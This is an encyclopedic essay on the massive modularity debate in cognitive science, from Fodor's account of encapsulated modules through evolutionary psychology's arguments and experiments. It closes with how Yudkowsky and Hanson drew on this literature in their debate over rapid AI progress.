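# The massive modularity debate and its bearing on artificial intelligence

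## What Fodor meant by a module, and why he thought reasoning is not modular

The massive modularity debate is a dispute in cognitive science and philosophy about the structure of the human mind. On one view, the mind is mostly a collection of specialized parts, called modules, for jobs such as recognizing faces or working out the grammar of a sentence. On the rival view, modules supply information, but reasoning depends on something general that can draw on anything a person knows. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) set the terms of the dispute in 1983.

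AI forecasters became interested in the modularity debate because the structure of the mind seemed to indicate what building one would take. Progress might be slow and spread across many groups if a mind needs hundreds of separate tools, but if it needs one general method, a single project might find that method and get far ahead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued over which was more likely, with the literature on modules as background. But psychology bears on these forecasts less directly than it seems to, because how a finished mind is organized, whether that organization is innate or learned, and how many discoveries it takes to build such a mind are separate questions.

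### From the eye to a belief

Fodor started from the computational theory of mind. On this theory, thinking is computation over mental representations structured much like sentences, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains. A computation is a physical process that responds to a symbol's form, regardless of its meaning. For example, someone who believes that it is raining and the shops are shut can conclude that it is raining. A machine can take the same step by applying a rule that turns any string of the form "P and Q" into "P", without understanding what rain is. With well-chosen rules, true beliefs lead to further true beliefs, which shows how a physical thing could reason.

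In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) asked which parts of the mind are modules. He illustrated his answer with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two horizontal lines are the same length, but the one with fins splaying outward at its ends looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads.

A viewer looks at two equal lines on a page, one of which looks longer because of its fins. Transducers in the retina convert the light into signals that the rest of the mind can use, without adding or removing information. An input system, in this case a part of vision, then infers from the signals how the objects in front of the viewer are laid out, and its output is that one line is longer than the other. The central systems, Fodor's name for the processes that fix beliefs and make plans, weigh this output against whatever else the viewer knows. A viewer who has measured the lines concludes that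 they are equal, although the one with the fins still looks longer.

So the viewer has a belief directly relevant to the problem the visual system is solving, but the belief doesn't change how things look. Fodor called this informational encapsulation, meaning that the system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, compared a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The computer can use its current input and that database, but at least some of what the rest of the mind knows is unavailable to it.

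Fodor's opponents were the "New Look" psychologists, above all Jerome Bruner, who held that perception is continuous with thought. They argued, with good reason, that perception involves inference, because the pattern of light on the retina fits many different arrangements of objects and the perceiver has to contribute information to interpret it. Fodor accepted this but denied that it made perception open to everything a person believes. He compared perception with a reflex and a chess move. If a trusted friend jabs a finger toward your eye, you blink even if you are certain the friend would never touch you. The blink involves no inference and doesn't depend on your beliefs, whereas a chess move involves a great deal of inference and depends on what the player believes and wants. Fodor thought perception involves inference, like a chess move, but is unaffected by the perceiver's beliefs,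 like a blink. This is possible because the premises of an inference can come from a small store of information within the perceptual system.

Fodor also thought the arrangement made biological sense. He argued that "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals," and that an animal needs to detect quickly what is in front of it and can tolerate some false alarms.

### The nine marks, and why encapsulation comes first

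Fodor declined to define "module". He listed nine features and counted a system as modular if it had most of them "to some interesting extent", so modularity comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) groups the nine features into clusters, which makes them easier to remember.

Encapsulation restricts the information a system can take in while it works. Limited central accessibility restricts what central systems can get from it before it has finished, so a listener becomes aware of what a speaker meant but has no access to the intermediate analyses of sound and grammar.

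Another group of features concerns how a module runs. Its operation is mandatory and fast, and its outputs are "shallow". English speakers, for example, cannot hear English as mere noise, even when they try. As evidence of speed, Fodor cited people who repeat speech as they hear it, with a lag of about a quarter of a second, and an experiment in which viewers matched pictures to descriptions. The viewers were right 70 percent of the time when each picture appeared for 125 milliseconds, and 96 percent of the time at 167 milliseconds. Shallowness is the vaguest of the nine features. Roughly, a module might identify something as a "dog" or "chair", but not as anything as theoretical as a "proton".

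Fodor thought that modules have a fixed neural architecture and break down in characteristic ways. For example, brain damage can remove a person's ability to recognize faces without affecting the rest of their sight or their intelligence. The claim about fixed architecture has held up less well, because a brain region that researchers once took to be dedicated to faces also responds to cars and birds.

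The remaining features are domain specificity, meaning that a system deals with only one restricted subject matter, and a characteristic pace and sequence of development. Children everywhere produce single words at around 12 months and complex grammar at around 24, which Fodor read as a sign that the system is innate. In a commentary printed with Fodor's *Precis*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg argued that practice might produce modules too, including modules for fairly complex skills, because experienced drivers and readers do automatically what beginners do with effort. If Sternberg was right, finding a module in an adult does not show that it is innate.

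Domain specificity and encapsulation are easy to confuse. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, domain specificity limits the inputs a mechanism can process, while encapsulation limits the information it can use in doing so. A face-recognizer that checked your diary to see whom you were due to meet would be domain-specific, because it processes only faces, but the use of your diary means it would not be encapsulated.

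Fodor treated encapsulation as more or less essential to a module because it helps to explain so many of the other marks. An encapsulated system can finish quickly because it has little information to consult, and it runs whether or not the person wants it to because it has no access to that person's wishes. Processing that takes little computation also tends to yield shallow results. Encapsulation has a practical benefit for psychologists, who can study an encapsulated system without first having a theory of the whole mind. Fodor's argument that reasoning is not modular also depends on encapsulation.

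### Whether belief changes what people see

If beliefs and desires alter perception, Fodor's best examples of modules are not modules in his sense. Some experiments seem to show that they do. In a 2004 study by Jessica Witt, Dennis Proffitt and William Epstein, people who threw a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who threw a light one. Witt and other colleagues later reported that golfers' performance affected their estimates of the size of the hole.

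In 2016, Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that these experiments had mostly measured effects on judgment, memory or attention. People who throw a heavy ball find the target hard to hit, and may therefore judge it to be farther away even though it looks the same as before. A 2009 follow-up study supports this explanation. When the experimenters told participants to report only how far away the target looked, the effect of the heavy ball disappeared. Firestone and Scholl attributed the golfers' results to attention, since things people attend to tend to look larger and closer.

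The answer about the heavy ball is the stronger of the two because it has been tested. It also fits Fodor's 1985 condition that a genuine counterexample must show an effect on perception itself and not on a later decision. On the answer about golf, the hole may really look bigger, so vision remains encapsulated only if attention selects what vision processes without changing how vision processes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the case against encapsulated vision weaker than its proponents suppose, though researchers still dispute how far vision is encapsulated.

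Charles Lindholm pointed out in a 2011 letter to the London Review of Books that W. H. R. Rivers, on an expedition to the Torres Straits in 1898, had found Melanesians less prone to the Müller-Lyer illusion than Europeans. Later work found hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari nearly immune. One explanation is that people who grow up among right-angled corners learn to see the figures as three-dimensional. This counts against the idea that genes alone fix how people see the lines, but it is compatible with encapsulation, which requires only that learning the truth about the lines doesn't change how they look to an adult.

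### The argument about central systems

Fodor's claim about perception was only half of his position. The other half was that central systems are not modular at all, and he had an argument for it:

1. Central systems fix beliefs.
2. Fixing beliefs is "isotropic" and "Quinean".
3. No encapsulated system can carry out a process that is isotropic and Quinean.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore central systems are not modules.

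A process of belief fixation is isotropic if anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Fodor modeled belief fixation on science, where a fact from one field can bear on a distant one. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives an example from solar physics and evolutionary theory. An estimate of how long the Sun has been burning limits the time that natural selection has had to work, yet nobody could have listed the Sun's fuel in advance as relevant to biology.

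"Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, means that the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole belief system. Suppose a conjuror closes a hand over a coin and opens it empty. What the audience saw is consistent both with sleight of hand and with the coin having ceased to exist. People prefer sleight of hand because the alternative would upset nearly everything else they believe about coins. The support for each hypothesis depends on how well it fits with their beliefs as a whole, and a system that had access to only a small part of those beliefs could not assess that fit.

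Reasoning with these two features is global inference, in which any belief may be relevant and the whole system of beliefs affects the conclusion. It is hard to see how an encapsulated system could do this, so critics have mostly challenged premises 2 and 4. Pinker (2005) objected to premise 2 in *So How Does the Mind Work*, arguing that Fodor had modelled everyday inference on the achievements of science. Dietrich and Fields similarly find a commitment to ideal rationality in Fodor's thesis. These objections have some force, since ordinary people often overlook relevant facts. But Fodor's argument requires only that their reasoning be fairly global, not ideal, and this is difficult to deny when someone can solve a problem at work by remembering something from a holiday.

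Denying premise 4 requires giving up less. Carruthers allows a module to draw on some outside information, but not all of it. Fodor's conclusion does not follow for modules of that kind, and defenders of massive modularity, the thesis that the mind is modular throughout, have generally relaxed the definition in a similar way. Fodor's argument still applies to modules in his own, stricter sense.

Fodor did not welcome his conclusion, because he thought science makes progress where it can isolate a simple subsystem that behaves much the same on its own as it does within the larger system. He thought modules could be studied this way but global processes could not. He drew from this a mock "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", which holds that the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it.

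### From global inference to the limits of computation

In 1983 Fodor used his observation about global inference to argue against the idea that reasoning is modular. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he used the same observation to argue against the belief that the computational theory of mind accounts for most of how the mind works. He was responding to two books whose optimism baffled him, Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works* and Henry Plotkin's *Evolution in Mind*.

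The argument starts from the premise that classical computations respond to local properties of symbols, which a symbol has regardless of what else is in the mind. For example, the rule that turns "P and Q" into "P" depends on the parts of one symbol and their arrangement. But much human thinking is inference to the best explanation, also called abduction, as when a person sees wet streets and dripping trees and concludes that it rained. Which explanation is best depends on global properties of sets of beliefs. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke lists simplicity, relevance and centrality among these properties.

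A belief's form does not determine properties such as how much the belief complicates a plan. The thought that no trains will run tomorrow complicates a plan to visit a cousin by rail but makes no difference to a plan to paint the kitchen, even though the thought has the same parts in the same order in both cases. A process that responds only to those parts and their order therefore cannot determine how much the thought complicates a plan.

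One possible solution is to give the process the entire belief system as a single symbol, so that simplicity depends on the form of something the process can inspect. But reasoning that had to go through every belief before drawing each small conclusion would be too slow to be useful. The other possible solution is to consult only the relevant beliefs, but then something has to select them. Schneider's *Yes, it does* therefore separates two problems in Fodor's book, one about global properties and one about relevance.

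The difficulty about relevance is known in AI as the frame problem. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it as the logical problem of how a program can represent what an action leaves unchanged without a separate statement for every unchanged fact. If a robot carries a cup of coffee to another room, for example, the coffee moves with the cup, but the walls stay the same colour. Philosophers, including Fodor, took the problem more broadly and asked how a thinker knows which beliefs to reconsider when something changes, without first examining them all for relevance.

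Fodor treated AI's record on this problem as evidence. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had tried to capture common sense with "scripts", "frames" and expert systems. A script for a restaurant sets out the usual order of events, from sitting down to paying. It works only if the programmer has included the facts that matter, so it fails if the kitchen unexpectedly catches fire. The programmer has decided in advance what is relevant, but a theory of thought ought to explain how the mind does this. Fodor called such devices "jumped-up habits". Work on vision and on parsing sentences had meanwhile produced real insight, and he offered his division of the mind as an explanation of why that work had succeeded and the work on common sense had failed.

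This evidence is only suggestive. Sternberg complained that Fodor had dismissed the work of Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and others in about ten pages. A few decades of failure may show that a problem is hard, or that a field is young. People also wrote these programs' rules and facts by hand, so their failure doesn't show how well a system that learned from data would do.

Fodor's conclusion was narrower than his book's title might suggest. He thought classical computation, in which rules operate on the form of sentence-like symbols, was part of the truth about the mind and the best theory anyone had. In his view it suited modules but did not explain global inference, and so left out much of what is most characteristic of human thought. He did not conclude that machines cannot think, or that no other kind of computation could explain global inference. He allowed that somebody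 might eventually solve the problem, but "not with the tools that we currently have in hand". Pinker objected that Fodor's argument applied only to a Turing-machine design that Pinker had never attributed to the brain, and that the notion of computation Fodor himself had made popular also covers parallel and analogue systems.

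## The case for a mind made of modules, and the objections

Fodor confined modules largely to perception and language. From the late 1980s, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that reasoning and decision-making are modular too. They helped found evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a product of natural selection and tries to infer its design from the problems that human ancestors faced. On their version of massive modularity, the mind contains hundreds or thousands of modules for tasks such as choosing food, finding a mate and working out what other people want. Pinker popularized the idea in *How the Mind Works* (1997).

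### A looser meaning of "module"

These writers define a module as any part of the mind whose organization suits it to a particular job, a property known as functional specialization. Unlike Fodor, they do not require a module to be encapsulated. Pinker wrote in 1997 that modules are defined by what they do with information, not necessarily by which information they can get. He also warned against picturing them as snap-in components, because a module's tissue might be spread across the brain.

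Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) argue in *Functional Specialization and the Adaptationist Program* that Fodor changed the meaning of "module." Programmers in artificial intelligence had used the word for any program organized to perform a particular function. Fodor replaced this definition with a set of criteria that Ermer et al. call "eccentric."

The definition of "module" affects which objections apply. Suppose part of the mind specializes in judging whether someone is lying, and can use anything you remember about the speaker. Pinker could call this a module, but Fodor could not, and Fodor's argument about global inference does not apply to it. However, Pinker's looser definition may make the thesis too easy to accept, since almost everyone thinks the mind has parts with different jobs.

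In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, Samuels (1998) drew a bolder thesis from the features that evolutionary psychologists usually ascribe to modules. They describe modules as domain-specific, innate, produced by natural selection and shared by all normal humans. The thesis that the reasoning parts of the mind consist mostly of such modules is far from obvious.

### Why natural selection might favor specialists

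Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, begin with the engineering point that a device that does two different jobs usually has to compromise between them, whereas two devices can each do one job well. The body, for example, has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes because each predator requires a different response: climbing a tree for a leopard, looking up or diving into the bushes for an eagle, and standing up to search the grass for a snake. If the monkeys had only one alarm call, listeners would not know which of these to do. Cosmides and Tooby infer that where two problems have different solutions, natural selection will tend to produce two specialized mechanisms.

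On this argument, a general-purpose mind might have coped, only less well. But Cosmides and Tooby also claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. Trial-and-error learning needs a standard of error, and they hold that no single standard fits every domain. For example, avoiding relatives is right when choosing a sexual partner but wrong when a relative needs help. A learner that somehow discovered the rule about sex would have no general way to tell how far to extend it.

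Experience could not supply the right standards either, because what counts as success in evolution often shows up only over many generations. Cosmides and Tooby's example, which Samuels quotes, is a rule from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Natural selection favors helping a relative when

C < rB

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. Costs and benefits are changes in each one's chances of reproducing. For a full sibling r is 1/2, so helping pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. For a first cousin r is 1/8, and the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. Nothing a person sees when looking at a cousin reveals these figures, and no later event shows whether the help was too much or too little.

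Ermer and colleagues give the example of sickness in pregnancy. Some toxins that an adult's liver handles easily can harm an embryo. A pregnant woman could not learn from experience which foods to avoid, since she eats thousands of compounds, early miscarriages often go unnoticed, and a birth defect could have many causes. But natural selection acts on the results of different eating habits across millions of women and thousands of generations. They argue that it produced a mechanism that makes women more easily nauseated when the embryo is most at risk.

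Cosmides and Tooby's remaining argument concerns the number of possibilities a mind has to consider. Suppose a plan consists of 25 yes-or-no choices. Each choice doubles the number of possible plans, so there are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, and checking one per second would take about 388 days. If the planner already knows the right answer to 15 of the choices, only 1,024 plans remain, which would take about 17 minutes to check. They conclude that a mind with no built-in knowledge of what matters in each domain could not reach decisions in time for them to be useful.

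These arguments work best for motivation. It is hard to see how anyone could learn from scratch what to find appetizing or repellent, so evolution must have supplied at least some of the standards. The arguments work less well for reasoning, because the same inference can serve many goals. Someone who reasons that a thing isn't in the tent, so it must be by the river, might be looking for food or for a lost child. Cosmides and Tooby complain that psychologists have studied how people acquire knowledge and neglected how they regulate action. But Fodor's central systems acquire knowledge, or at least beliefs, and a belief about food is true or false in the same sense as a belief about a cousin.

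### A general reasoner with a library

Samuels granted, for the sake of argument, that humans need a great deal of innate, specialized structure, but he argued that this structure could consist of specialized knowledge rather than specialized mechanisms. On his "library model", general-purpose reasoning draws on innate stores of information about subjects such as physical objects, numbers and other people's minds. Perception and language may still be modular, as Fodor thought.

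Samuels pointed out that "domain-general" can describe any mechanism that works on many subjects, or only one that also has no innate knowledge of them. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments count against a mind made only of mechanisms without innate knowledge. But a mechanism that works on many subjects could start out with the information that incest is harmful, or even with Hamilton's rule. In the example of the 25 choices, knowing 15 of the answers shrinks the search to 1,024 sequences, whether those answers belong to a specialized mechanism or to stored information that a general one consults.

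This is a good reply to the claim that evolution requires modules. But it leaves the library model with a version of Fodor's problem about relevance, since a reasoner with a large library still has to find the right book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuels later argued that a system can have access to a whole database without searching all of it. So fast reasoning requires some way of choosing where to look, but not a mechanism that is cut off from most of what the person knows.

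### The Wason selection task

The general arguments do not settle the choice between modules and a library, so much depends on experiments. The best-known evidence for a module in reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

In an abstract version, four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 cannot break it, since the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Many people choose the A and the 4, and typically fewer than a quarter give the right answer.

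People do much better with certain everyday rules, such as a minimum age for drinking beer. Cosmides hypothesized that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. She suspected that this mechanism, rather than familiarity, explained the difference, so her experiments, published in 1989, used rules that no participant had seen before.

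One rule was that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face. Each card stood for one man, with what he was eating on one side and whether he had a tattoo on the other. In one story, the elders of a fictional island people reserved cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, for married men, and a tattoo showed that a man was married. About three-quarters of participants given this story correctly chose the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo. When a different story presented the rule as merely describing who ate what on the island, only about a fifth answered correctly.

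Cosmides also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." The logically correct cards are then the tattooed man and the man eating something else. But a cheat is still an untattooed man who eats cassava, and about two-thirds of participants chose the cards that would expose him. Almost nobody chose those cards when the reversed rule was only a description. The cheating story led people away from the logical answer here, so it did not simply make them more logical.

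Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered another explanation in 1995. They argued that people given the task draw whatever consequences of the rule come most easily to mind, rather than testing it logically, and stop when they have found enough to make the rule worth stating. Given a rule about vowels and even numbers, people think of vowels with even numbers, so they pick the A and the 4. A story about illicit cassava-eating makes them think of the forbidden combination instead, so they pick the cards that could reveal it.

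If this is right, people should do just as well with a story that involves no cheating, provided that it draws attention to the combination that would break the rule. Sperber and his colleagues tested the rule that if a woman has a child, she has had sex, using a story that mentioned virgins having children by artificial insemination. Most participants chose correctly, although the story contained no benefit and no requirement. Success on the task is therefore not by itself evidence of cheater detection. Sperber objected to the test, but he was himself a leading defender of massive modularity.

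Fodor thought the two versions set different problems. In the version with letters and numbers, the participant has to find out whether a conditional statement is true. In the cassava version, the participant takes it as given that the rule is in force. The "if" part only identifies the men to whom the rule applies, and the rule requires them to have a tattoo. The participant can therefore look for men who breach this requirement, which is easier than working out what would make a conditional false.

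The case of R.M., a patient with damage on both sides of the brain to areas involved in emotion and social judgment, is hard to explain with Fodor's account. In a study reported in 2002, Valerie Stone and colleagues, including Cosmides and Tooby, tested R.M. on rules about social exchange, like the one about cassava, and rules about precautions, which say that anyone who does something dangerous must take a certain safety measure. R.M. solved 70 percent of the precaution problems but only 39 percent of the exchange problems, whereas people without brain damage did about equally well on both. Both kinds of rule impose a requirement, so Fodor's distinction cannot explain the gap. The relevance account would have to show that the exchange problems were harder to understand in some way that affected R.M. but not other people.

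R.M. is only one patient, and even a clean result would not show that the damage was to a mechanism rather than a store of knowledge. Samuels had already described this problem using evidence about how people understand one another's beliefs. In a standard test, Sally leaves a marble in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the participant has to say where Sally will look. Autistic people of normal intelligence often fail, while people with Williams syndrome, who have low IQs, usually pass. These results suggest that autism damages a module for understanding minds, but it could equally damage a store of knowledge about minds. R.M. might likewise have lost knowledge about social exchange that a general reasoning system would otherwise have used.

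### Fodor's objections in 2000

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*, Fodor denied that evolution gives any special support to massive modularity. Human brains are physically much like those of other apes, yet human minds seem very different. Nobody knows how changes in the brain affect thought, so a small physical change might have greatly reorganized thinking, without long selection for each new ability. Even if selection did shape human reasoning, it might have produced a general ability to reason.

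The usual argument for treating mental abilities as adaptations is that chance does not build complex and useful things. Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection is the only known explanation for organs as intricate as the visual system, and Pinker made the same argument against Fodor in 2005. This is a persuasive case for adaptation, but it doesn't show that each adaptation is a module. Selection may not even be able to act on mental abilities one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by James Woodward and Fiona Cowie, who note that some traits cannot change independently. Having two lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, and the growth of brain areas seems to be similarly constrained.

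Fodor's other objection was about how a module gets its input. A cheater-detection module works only on social exchanges, so something has to recognize a situation as an exchange before the module can start. If a single mechanism sorts situations and sends each one to the appropriate module, that mechanism handles a wider range of situations than any of those modules. If each module has its own sorting mechanism, we still have to explain how those mechanisms get their inputs. The regress could stop at the senses if all exchanges shared some distinctive look or sound, but they don't.

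Pinker replied in 2005 that Fodor had attributed the wrong theory to him. He had argued for specialized systems that may share information, not for encapsulated ones. Sharing makes the input problem easier, because the same information can be available to many systems at once. The anthropologist Clark Barrett compared such systems in 2005 to enzymes, which float among many kinds of molecule and act only on those that fit them, without anything directing the molecules to them. Ermer and colleagues describe a system of this kind for understanding other minds. It responds to simple cues, such as an object moving by itself or reacting to what you do, which were good signs of a living agent in the ancestral environment.

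Cues like these can explain why people attribute thoughts to a dog and not to a rockslide, but it is less clear that they would be enough to identify an exchange. Whether a colleague's favor creates an obligation may depend on what the colleague said last year or who else was in the room. Fodor's objection is compatible with a great many modules, but makes it hard to believe that all the mind's mechanisms are equally specialized.

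### Flexible thought from specialized parts

One objection is that modules that evolved to solve hunter-gatherers' problems would leave people unable to handle anything new. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby take their first answer from William James, who argued in 1890 that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. A mind with more specialized abilities can solve more kinds of problems. They add that other circuits must integrate what the specialized ones produce.

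In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems. Desert ants have it, since they can wander far in search of food and then walk home in a straight line. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to improvise solutions to new problems. In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to reach goals despite obstacles by making decisions according to rational rules, and Cosmides and Tooby think this definition captures much of improvisational intelligence.

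Their example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips his arrows with poison from a local beetle. Only one species in the area supplies the poison, and only at the larval stage. The facts that make this method work are too local for a mechanism to have evolved specifically for poisoning arrows with beetles.

Cosmides and Tooby regard this as a deep puzzle. Evolution can adapt a mind only to situations that recur over many generations, yet the hunter exploits a new one. They suggest that a new situation is usually a new combination of familiar elements. A person can see the same man as a physical object, an animal, a son or someone with beliefs, and each description activates a different specialized system. A mind with more of these systems can find more ways to deal with the situation.

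Combining information in this way is risky, because much of it is true only in certain places or for certain purposes. The mushrooms here may be edible while those three miles away are poisonous. Knowing that Bo believes his arrows are at the camp helps to predict where he will go, but it won't help anyone find the arrows if a thief has moved them. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind tags information to mark where it applies. They call these tags, together with the rules that control how the information moves, "scope syntax". Scope syntax also allows people to reason about what has not happened. A parent can imagine a knife at the edge of a counter and a toddler reaching for it, and conclude that the child would get hurt, without storing the injury as a fact.

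This is a serious attempt to explain flexible thought, and it brings Cosmides and Tooby closer to Fodor than the slogans suggest. They say that in humans information from different domains interacts to a degree unknown in other animals, and such interaction is much of what Fodor's central systems were for. Scope syntax explains how a mind could prevent a false or local belief from corrupting the rest, but not how the hunter, out of everything he knows, came to think of the beetle. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody yet has a full account of improvisational intelligence.

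Other researchers doubt that specialized mechanisms set humans apart. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that genetic changes increased the overall amount of information that humans can process and share among systems such as memory, attention and learning. In their view, differences in this general capacity confound the evidence for domain-specific explanations.

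### Whether the two sides were talking about the same thing

In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) concluded that the decades-long dispute was a misunderstanding. They compare the mind to vanilla ice cream, which one can describe by its taste, by the structure of the vanillin molecule, or by the physics of the molecule's particles. These descriptions are compatible, but it would be a mistake to look for the taste in a drawing of the molecule. One can likewise describe the mind as a person who believes and decides (the intentional level), as mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs (the functional level), or as brain cells and chemistry (the implementational level).

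Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor at the intentional level. He defined encapsulation by contrast with everything the organism knows, and he held that "mechanisms that operate as modules presuppose mechanisms that don't." Pietraszewski and Wertz take his central systems to be the self under another name, which makes a module any part of the mind outside the self's reach. At the functional level there is no self, only mechanisms, and none of them has access to everything, so all are equally encapsulated. Evolutionary psychologists work at this level, and when they call the mind modular they mean it consists of mechanisms with different functions. Pietraszewski and Wertz consider this an obvious consequence of natural selection and recommend giving up the word "module".

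Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, agrees that writers have used "modularity" inconsistently but denies that this explains the whole dispute. Many people on both sides understand modularity as domain specificity, and a mechanism can be domain-specific whether or not there is a central self. Egeland also notes that Fodor seems to be writing about mechanisms in his 2000 book. That reading fits Fodor's argument about global inference, which does not depend on any claim about a self.

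Egeland also denies that massive modularity follows from natural selection. He illustrates this with the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. In its simplest form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is fitness, and bars indicate averages. The average rises if individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. With a few further assumptions one can derive Hamilton's rule from this equation, but one cannot derive the claim that the mind consists of many domain-specific mechanisms. Only evidence about actual minds can establish that.

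Egeland suggests that researchers say which of Fodor's features they mean by "module" and then derive predictions. His example is intelligence testing. If people have a general mental ability, those who do well on one kind of task should tend to do well on others, whereas there is no particular reason to expect this if the mind has many independent mechanisms. Test scores do show this pattern, which favors a general ability, but anything that affected many specialized mechanisms at once, such as poor nutrition in childhood, could also produce it.

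## What Yudkowsky and Hanson took from this literature

Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought the human mind has many specialized parts. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought one AI project might suddenly outrun the rest of the world, a scenario known as "foom", while Hanson thought this very unlikely. Yudkowsky drew openly on evolutionary psychology. Hanson also used the word "modules" but argued mainly from the economics of innovation.

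### Yudkowsky's debt to Cosmides and Tooby

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), published in a book in 2007, proposes a design for an artificial mind. It starts from Cosmides and Tooby's account of how evolution builds complex organs.

One thing he took from them is that all normal members of a species share its complex adaptations. Suppose an eye needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that each gene occurs independently in 20 percent of people. The chance that someone has all five is

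(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125

A gene that depends on others can spread only once those others are common. If the other genes needed for an eye were rare, almost nobody would have a working eye, so a gene for a lens would hardly ever benefit its carrier. Yudkowsky concluded that humans share nearly all their complex mental machinery, and that the differences between them are a "surface froth". He argued that AI researchers should therefore try to understand what separates a human from an amoeba, and focus less on what makes one person slightly cleverer than another.

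Yudkowsky also took from Cosmides and Tooby the idea that intelligence has no single essence. They had written that evolution has no particular tendency to build organisms on simple and general principles. Yudkowsky accused AI researchers of "physics envy", by which he meant that they kept looking for one process, such as deduction or parallel processing, that would explain everything. He thought you can't build a mind just from knowing that neurons produce intelligence, any more than you can build a bicycle just from knowing that it consists of atoms.

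This is a fair complaint about theories that name one feature of the brain and stop there. But evolution building one complicated mind doesn't show that every mind has to be complicated. Yudkowsky himself called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

### Parts that do jobs inside the mind

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known modules deal with problems in the outside world, such as cheats and poisonous food. Yudkowsky was more interested in parts that serve the rest of the mind. He compared them to the heart, which supplies the whole body with oxygen rather than being specialized for catching prey. A person whose heart fails loses every ability, not just hunting. Damage to such a part of the mind should be much less selective than it was in the patient R.M., who lost much of his ability to reason about social exchange but still solved most problems about precautions.

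To show how such parts might work together, Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smooth edges. He guessed that the concept "triangular" had supplied a flat shape, that his mind had turned it into a pyramid because bulbs are three-dimensional, and that it had then rounded the edges because they would be sharp in glass. The whole process seemed to take less than a second. On his theory, the visual system does much of this work, so it is used for thinking as well as seeing. He offered the example as an illustration rather than evidence, which was sensible because people have little access to how they form mental images.

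Yudkowsky thought that many AI programs had failed because they left out these lower levels, and he applied this to the frame problem. Researchers who didn't know how a computer adds might try to store the answer to every sum of two 32-bit numbers. They would need 2⁶⁴ entries, or about 18 billion billion, whereas a few rules for combining digits would give the same answers. He suspected that attempts to program common sense were often tables of this kind, full of facts that people work out by picturing a situation.

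That is a plausible account of what went wrong with scripts. Someone who can picture a fire in a restaurant kitchen doesn't need a stored script for it. But the account doesn't answer Fodor's question about relevance, because the person still has to think of the fire before picturing it.

### Many parts and rapid growth

Evolution cannot plan, so every step towards a complex organ has to be useful as soon as it appears. Our ancestors therefore acquired many specialized abilities before general intelligence appeared. Yudkowsky argued that human designers could work in a different order, because they can change several parts together and build a part now because a later one will need it. They might begin with crude versions of all the necessary parts, designed to work as a whole. Once this system had any intelligence, it could help to build the rest.

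Yudkowsky thus held that a mind has many parts and also expected rapid growth. These views are consistent because the number of parts affects how hard it is to build the first working system, while the speed of later improvement depends on how much the system's intelligence helps to improve it. His argument is stronger on the first point than on the second, because a designer who can change ten parts at once may not know which ten changes would help.

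In 2008 the two men debated foom in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of almost everyone else. But the team never came close to dominating the industry. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are seldom enough, because tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

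In reply, Yudkowsky put most weight on feedback, especially how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers work but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be changing the designer. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about such an AI, but better evidence against assuming that a head start in useful tools will keep growing.

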